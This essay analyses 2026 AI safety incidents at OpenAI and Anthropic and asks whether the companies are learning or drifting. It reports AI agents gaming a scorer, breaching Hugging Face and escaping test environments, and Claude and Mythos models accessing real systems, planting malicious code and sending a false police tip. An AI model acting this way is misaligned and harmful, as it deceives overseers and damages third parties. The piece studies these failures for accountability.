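| 5 July | After an internal service failed, responders found an administrator-level breach of it | They took it offline and rebuilt it, and security tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were at risk |
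| 19–20 July | Another alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI discovered its part in the breach about a week later, about eight weeks after the first observation in May.

At OpenAI's request, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and that about 700 had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks as intended. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. This extreme form of gaming was pointless, since OpenAI found that its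 own version of the scorer never made the check the agents were trying to defeat.

People at OpenAI may simply have failed to understand what they were seeing. The company calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and an on-call engineer in June had no earlier case to compare it with. The team's observations from May also did not reach the people who needed them in July, as in Turner's theory of scattered warnings. Novelty is a weaker explanation for restarting the tests on 7 July, because by then there had been two alerts and a serious internal breach. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a quicker response.

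The delay may also have made the later behaviour more likely. The research model that did most of the damage was in training while agents had access to the message board and the internet. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common over a training run that contributed to this model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using such methods. If training rewards a model for exploiting a flaw in the set-up, the model learns to look for more flaws, and each week without correction strengthens that tendency. This would be compounding in the strict sense, but OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed, and it has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the flaws.

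Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the nearest thing to such a comparison. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. Before this training, the same model misbehaved less. This is good evidence that rewarding small cheats can produce worse behaviour in new settings, but the training used an artificially high concentration of tasks that allowed cheating, and the experiment cannot show how much the effect mattered at OpenAI.

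If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, it would have lost one evaluation. Stopping it might not have prevented the breach, since agents in several separate runs were involved. By 25 July the company had shut down all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it.

Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, staff have 30 minutes after a monitor reports a severe problem to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the eve of the *Challenger* launch, engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

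### Pressure to release on time

The strongest evidence that an incentive contributed to the breach is a New York Times report, which DT Next carried as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Months before the breach, two employees emailed senior executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures as a result.

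This is a nearly textbook case of production pressure, and the Times based its account partly on messages it had seen. However, the research model that led the attack was never meant for release, although the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale. A deadline could have affected the research model only indirectly, for example by setting how much monitoring all tests received. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company took all such concerns seriously, while recognising "a need to move faster" on security.

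In November 2026 a Reuters report, carried by NDTV as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, traced similar complaints back to before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Five people said staff had taken their worries to OpenAI's leaders and board. Some came away thinking managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Most of these warnings concerned theft by outsiders. In 2023, for example, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with board members after a hacker stole details of a model.

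One complaint is directly relevant to the 2026 breach. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments where it tests new models, and that staff often modified these tools without checking whether the changes were safe. OpenAI says that it now reviews the tools regularly. It also told Reuters that its recent actions show that its security programme is working, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

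Both reports appeared after the breach, when former staff with a grievance had more reason to speak and journalists had more reason to listen. Neither can show how many other warnings OpenAI received or how many it acted on. But the accounts agree with each other, and some outsiders had similar experiences. Patrick Wardle, a software analyst, said his team's report of a serious flaw sat in the official reporting scheme until he contacted friends at the company. After researchers at the security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI's systems in July to demonstrate a weakness, OpenAI's head of security sent them a message calling their efforts "pretty sad". He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

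Pressure to release models quickly therefore probably affected how closely OpenAI watched its tests. There is too little evidence to tell whether it also affected the decision of 27 June. OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for that decision, and Forlini reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, after all the early signs had appeared.

### Incidents that Anthropic did not notice

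Anthropic started looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the breach. A week later, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. An outside company had built the test environments. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly left the connection open.

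Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, pointed out in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. While gathering records for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a set that their search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search from roughly 141,000 test records to 481 million, of which a Claude model examined 9.2 million more closely. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the wider search found no other case as serious.

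These months show how long Anthropic took to notice, but they can't be counted as a correction delay because nobody outside the company knows whether it ignored an internal warning. Casar had asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the testing company saw unusual activity before 23 July, and wrote that the reply did not address the question. The open connection looks like a simple mistake. It is harder to explain why nobody checked, since the first search took only a week. Anthropic says it generally reviewed a sample of test records after the event, and there is too little evidence to say whether haste, cost or misplaced trust in the set-up explains that.

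Errors in the set-up explain only part of what the models did. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). All four models faced the same situation, so the difference came from the models, and probably from how Anthropic had trained them.

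Anthropic's own account describes production pressure. By spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide each case, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In April Anthropic froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and rebuilt the checking process. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks then in use. The company suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents.

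The freeze is the clearest case here of a developer acting on internal warnings before an outside event forced it to. In February of that year, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training on one model after noticing that the model had begun writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to score better for honesty. But the spring effort focused on training and the company's own systems, and Anthropic admits that the effort missed tests, particularly those run by outside partners. The only evidence of how thorough the rest of the effort was comes from Anthropic itself.

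In October Anthropic disclosed further, less serious cases. One model had submitted an invented witness statement about an unsolved murder through a police force's tip form, and the force's filters had discarded it as spam. Anthropic decided to cut internet access in all its internal tests until it had confirmed that its safeguards worked, according to *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) on the Japanese technology site ITmedia.

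### The cost of stopping

Neither company has published what its pauses cost in money, but both have described some of the work they gave up.

| Company | Measure | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Froze changes to training tasks | About a month from April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Moved product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 people, with most teams finished by early summer |
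| Anthropic | Paused security tests and higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks, some of which were still paused at the end of August |
| OpenAI | Shut down the research model and its derivatives, and delayed its most advanced training runs | From July |
| OpenAI | Moved production engineers to security | A quarter of them in August, according to one of Reuters' sources |
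| OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models | From late September |
| OpenAI | Decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September |

Anthropic's 150 engineers began this work before the July disclosures, so their reassignment was not a response to the incidents. If each engineer cost the company $500,000 a year and spent three months on the work, the total cost would be about $19 million, plus whatever the company lost by pausing most new features. OpenAI took most of its measures after the breach, though it says it was already developing some of its new methods for training safer models.

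OpenAI's September pause came after its latest model got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of old records then found other cases that nobody had detected. DT Next reports that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised security concerns. In that instance, the concerns did reach the company's leaders and stopped a commercial launch. The safeguards' failure also means that the changes made after July had not yet removed the cause.

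The pauses do not seem to have slowed Anthropic much overall. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated in November that the company was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Development might have been faster still without the pauses. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic removed a lot of sensitive detail before publication.

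### Three dismissed safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Both had pressed the company to keep its models' written reasoning readable, since investigators had relied on that reasoning to reconstruct the attack.

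OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". A Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that the company searched for the source of a leak after a news site published claims about the design of its Astra model. Investigators for the company asked to see the researchers' private messages with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help with the Hugging Face records. Some of those messages had been set to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the messaging app, Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

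Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny being the source of the leak and say that they followed the company's working norms at a time when it was still writing its rules for working with outside investigators. OpenAI made a different accusation against Wang, telling her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her the access for recruitment and had failed to remove it when she asked, and that she had told the company within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by mistake. All three told the Journal that they had never received a written explanation of what they were supposed to have mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the news site.

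The public evidence is not enough to show why OpenAI fired them. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting designs that competitors would like to copy, and it could enforce a confidentiality rule without wanting to silence critics. It could also enforce the rule more strictly against people who had been inconvenient. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the written policy, the investigators' findings and some record of how OpenAI treated other employees who used the same app.

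The firings could discourage later warnings whatever OpenAI's motive. Korbak and colleagues write that, until their dismissal, staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts. That is compatible with the complaints in the Times and Reuters reports, since managers can let people speak without acting on what they say. Korbak now says that former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns. If that is right, OpenAI will hear about fewer problems. His account is second-hand and he is in a dispute with the company, but OpenAI could check it by comparing the number of concerns staff reported before and after the firings. The three researchers asked the company to publish clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

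## Whether the analysis carries over to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic corrected some faults within days and missed others for months. This record is too mixed to show whether such companies are drifting. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are at least predisposed to drift, because four conditions that preceded the *Challenger* loss, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes are present in AI development.

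Production pressure comes from competition among a handful of companies and between the United States and China. Past success gives false assurance, because a developer trusts both a model and its tests more after the model passes them and causes no disaster. When safety researchers, product teams and executives work under different incentives, a finding may never reach anyone who can stop a launch. Independent oversight is weak because developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's staff certified its aircraft.

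Two of these conditions could compound. Each uneventful release makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next model, and each year of progress widens the gap between what developers and outsiders know. Barkett and colleagues also call the conditions at AI companies "compounded", but they mean that all four occur together. They say each earlier disaster involved only one, which is doubtful, since *Challenger* had schedule pressure, a run of safe flights and senior officials who never heard the engineers' objections.

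They rely on public evidence about AI companies, namely staff departures, policy revisions and research papers. They also cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as a sign that these dynamics occur in any organisation managing risk under competition, but that review searched only for studies that already used the concept.

Barkett and colleagues write that "consistency is not proof", and that the same departures and revisions would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions.

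### Six lessons from earlier disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors, reaches a similar diagnosis but differs on how new the problem is. It argues that people wrongly treat AI as an alien technology that needs its own theory of safety, and that the industry is repeating six familiar mistakes: misjudging risk, rewarding the wrong things, working in a permanent rush, suppressing bad news, assuming that safe parts make a safe system, and pushing responsibility onto users.

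Silicon Valley Bank is their example of suppressed bad news. An internal test by its risk staff showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bond portfolio. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed it. They suggest that an AI company would be doing the equivalent if it sent research on harms through its legal and publicity departments and treated the research as a threat to its reputation.

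Kroll and colleagues also warn about symbolic compliance, where an organisation writes the documents and sets up the committees that safety rules require without reducing risk. An official critic, for instance, achieves little if colleagues treat the criticism as a formality.

Their best counterexample is the "error budget", which software companies running large internet services use to set in advance how much failure they will accept. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, engineers can delay new features. Managers can usually overrule the delay, but the practice deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

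This shows that fast-moving technology companies can bind themselves. However, outages happen often enough to count and cost the company its own money, whereas a developer cannot count catastrophic AI failures month by month, and other people might bear most of the harm.

### How AI companies differ from NASA and Boeing

The most worrying difference is the possible size of the loss. In a hypothetical example, a developer worth $1 trillion plans a launch with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. A safeguard that removed the risk for $30 billion would be worth the cost to society but not to shareholders. The owners of insolvent thrifts had the same kind of incentive on a smaller scale.

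Barkett and colleagues add that a large enough AI failure might be impossible to recover from and too unclear to learn from, whereas investigators of earlier disasters could establish what had happened. However, a worldwide disaster would also affect an AI company's executives, which gives them a personal reason for caution, though this helps only if they believe the warnings. None of the historical cases involved a loss of this size, so they cannot show how likely one is. Kroll and colleagues reject such scenarios as a distraction from the risks of particular systems in use.

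Because AI lacks mature standards, developers can drift more easily, and the drift is harder to prove. NASA's engineers could compare the damage to a seal with a design that allowed none. AI developers have few such baselines, so whatever most of them do becomes normal. Even a careful company will revise its rules often in a new field, so frequent changes are weak evidence of drift.

Researchers can avoid this problem by using a standard from other industries. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scoring every version of a framework against the same criteria would show how far it had moved from the original.

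Fast release cycles increase production pressure and let false confidence build sooner. The shuttle took almost five years to complete the 24 successful flights before *Challenger*'s last. A developer that released a model every month would have as many precedents in two years. But a software company can reverse a bad release quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, although a reversal does little to fix a training fault that carries over from one model to the next.

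AI systems are also hard to inspect. Nobody can yet measure directly whether a model will behave as well in use as it did in tests, in the way an engineer can measure the erosion of a rubber ring. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site and had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

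Yet AI developers have written records of a kind NASA lacked, and these helped OpenAI and Anthropic find incidents they had missed. The records remain an advantage only while the models' written reasoning stays readable and reflects what the models are doing.

The difference most favourable to AI companies is that their staff and leaders discuss the danger in public, whereas Boeing never described its own aircraft as a danger to people. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes an OpenAI post saying that, if AI began improving itself without enough safeguards, it could become "on the whole, a danger to people".

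This counts against the part of Vaughan's theory in which people stop seeing a departure from the standard as dangerous. It counts much less against the part about production pressure, because people can understand a risk and still feel unable to slow down. Barkett and colleagues note that safety commentary is part of some developers' commercial identity, so public concern is weaker evidence than a cancelled launch, which costs the developer money.

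### A test to separate learning from drift

Barkett and colleagues propose checking what prompts companies to revise their safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should respond to new information about safety and make its thresholds more precise or stricter. If it is drifting, its revisions should respond to competitors, loosen the wording and give it more room to adjust its rules when rivals move ahead. The table applies this test to four prominent changes.

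| Change | Direction | Apparent trigger | Better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Mixed | Partly competition | Leans towards drift |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Looser on pausing, more reporting | Competition | Drift |
| OpenAI's safety cases, after July 2026 | Stricter | Hugging Face breach | Learning |
| OpenAI's outside assessors, November 2026 | Stricter than before, weaker than promised | Breach, a rival's pledge and political pressure | Unclear |

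OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises it as limiting the development or release of models according to their level of risk. Under the 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capabilities needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

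The clearest sign of drift is a clause about competitors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents it as a response to another developer releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, an article on the Romanian site TechRider.ro that relays a Fortune report, says OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause shows what OpenAI was preparing for rather than what it did, since a company can leave such a clause unused for years.

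OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on usage rules and monitoring instead. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the company's new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. He accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its commitments, though he welcomed the effort put into the update. Other specialists praised the framework's clearer risk categories and its attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards. One anonymous safety researcher thought it reasonable to handle disinformation through usage rules, because it is hard to test for in advance.

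The revision came soon after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. The Financial Times had reported that staff lacked the time to complete tests properly, according to *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* in Tom's Guide. OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, so its tests had to become faster too. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work, said automation had helped the company find "a good balance", according to *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* in The Decoder. Automated tests can be quicker and better, so shorter reviews alone don't prove that standards fell. Comparing how many known faults the old and new tests caught would show whether standards fell.

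Anthropic's revision is easier to classify because it explicitly makes pausing depend on competitors. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy also added published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

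There is a serious argument for such a condition. Suppose two companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19 per cent. If one company stops, the risk falls to 10 per cent. But if the other then takes its customers and staff, hurries, and raises its own risk to 19 per cent, the total risk is the same as before the pause. Every competitor can make this argument, however, and if they all do, nobody pauses. A revision can therefore be sensible for one company and still contribute to drift across the industry.

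Anthropic's later conduct also complicates the coding. It loosened its written policy on pausing, but in the same year it paused some of its work several times, and in April it did so on internal warnings alone.

### Safety cases and a public failure

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach looks much more like learning. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. The company called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted it could yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

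According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by mid-November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. Some changes closely match the cause. The agents had reached the internet from a supposedly closed environment, and OpenAI now thinks frontier models should be trained without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new system.

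These measures are more convincing than a change of wording because they take time and computing power. OpenAI says they slow its releases, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

But this is weaker evidence against drift than it looks. NASA redesigned its booster joint after *Challenger*, and Boeing rewrote its software after the MAX crashes. Theories of drift predict that organisations will tighten their rules after a public failure, so we can't use such changes to tell a company that learns from one that had been drifting until it was caught. Changes made after a private warning are more informative, because no outsider is demanding them. It would also be useful to see whether OpenAI keeps the new reviews when a rival releases a much better model, since pressure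 can return after reforms, as schedule pressure had at NASA by the late 1990s.

### Outside assessors with limited access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months, to assess whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
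- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This goes further than OpenAI's earlier practice. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as tests of models, to check claims about their capabilities and safeguards. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

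It also falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that nobody from the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the original pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the projects but pointed out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

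OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The agreements do contain some protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can also explain publicly how the conditions limited its work, as it notes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

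Short projects create another problem, because an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. INPO's nuclear inspectors, by contrast, have a permanent role. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least quarterly and clear ways to escalate a concern. That would reduce the incentive to be agreeable, provided the developer could not easily replace an assessor who criticised it.

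OpenAI's promise about assessors also exposes a weakness in the test. OpenAI made it after a rival had made one, so competition pushed the standard up. Barkett and colleagues expect competitive events to go with looser rules, but companies can also compete to look safe. Political pressure also played a part. OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, and California had just sued the company, alleging that it put growth before safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Law can prompt revisions as well. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document covering models subject to the European Union's AI Act.

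### Why four revisions cannot settle the question

There are only four changes, and three of them come from one company. If each were equally likely to fit either explanation, all four would fit the same one by chance one time in eight. Even a perfectly consistent record would therefore be weak evidence, and this record is mixed.

The timing of a revision is limited evidence of its cause, because so many events in AI could have prompted it. Suppose safety incidents and important releases by rivals each occur at random about once a month. Any given two-month period would have about an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one incident, and about a 75 per cent chance of containing both an incident and a release. About three-quarters of revisions would then come within two months after both kinds of event, and a researcher could pick whichever suited the argument. Coders who did not know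 the dates or the companies could judge more fairly whether a new text was stricter, but they still couldn't tell what had caused the change.

A published policy is also only a proxy for how carefully a company behaves. Legislators increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold developers to account, which gives companies a reason to improve the wording even if they don't improve their practices. A company could also halve its testing time without changing its framework.

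Internal records would be much more useful. The best would be a dated list of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and the leaders' decisions on them. If leaders rejected more of its advice in the weeks before a competitor's launch, that would be strong evidence of drift. If rejections were unrelated to competitors' launches, and safeguards became stricter after private warnings, the case for learning would be much stronger.

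Other records could test the same point:

- Drafts of each policy revision, with the reasons people gave for the changes.
- The hours of testing before each release, and the planned and actual release dates.
- Every exception to a safety rule, with the name of the person who approved it.
- Safety objections from staff, and the company's written replies.

Barkett and colleagues also suggest studying the accounts of researchers who have left AI companies. These accounts are valuable, but people who resign over safety are more likely than colleagues who stayed to have seen it neglected, or to think it was. Interviews with a random sample of current staff would correct for this bias, if the company let them speak freely.

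OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence decisions to release a model, which is closer to the evidence needed than anything in the first round.
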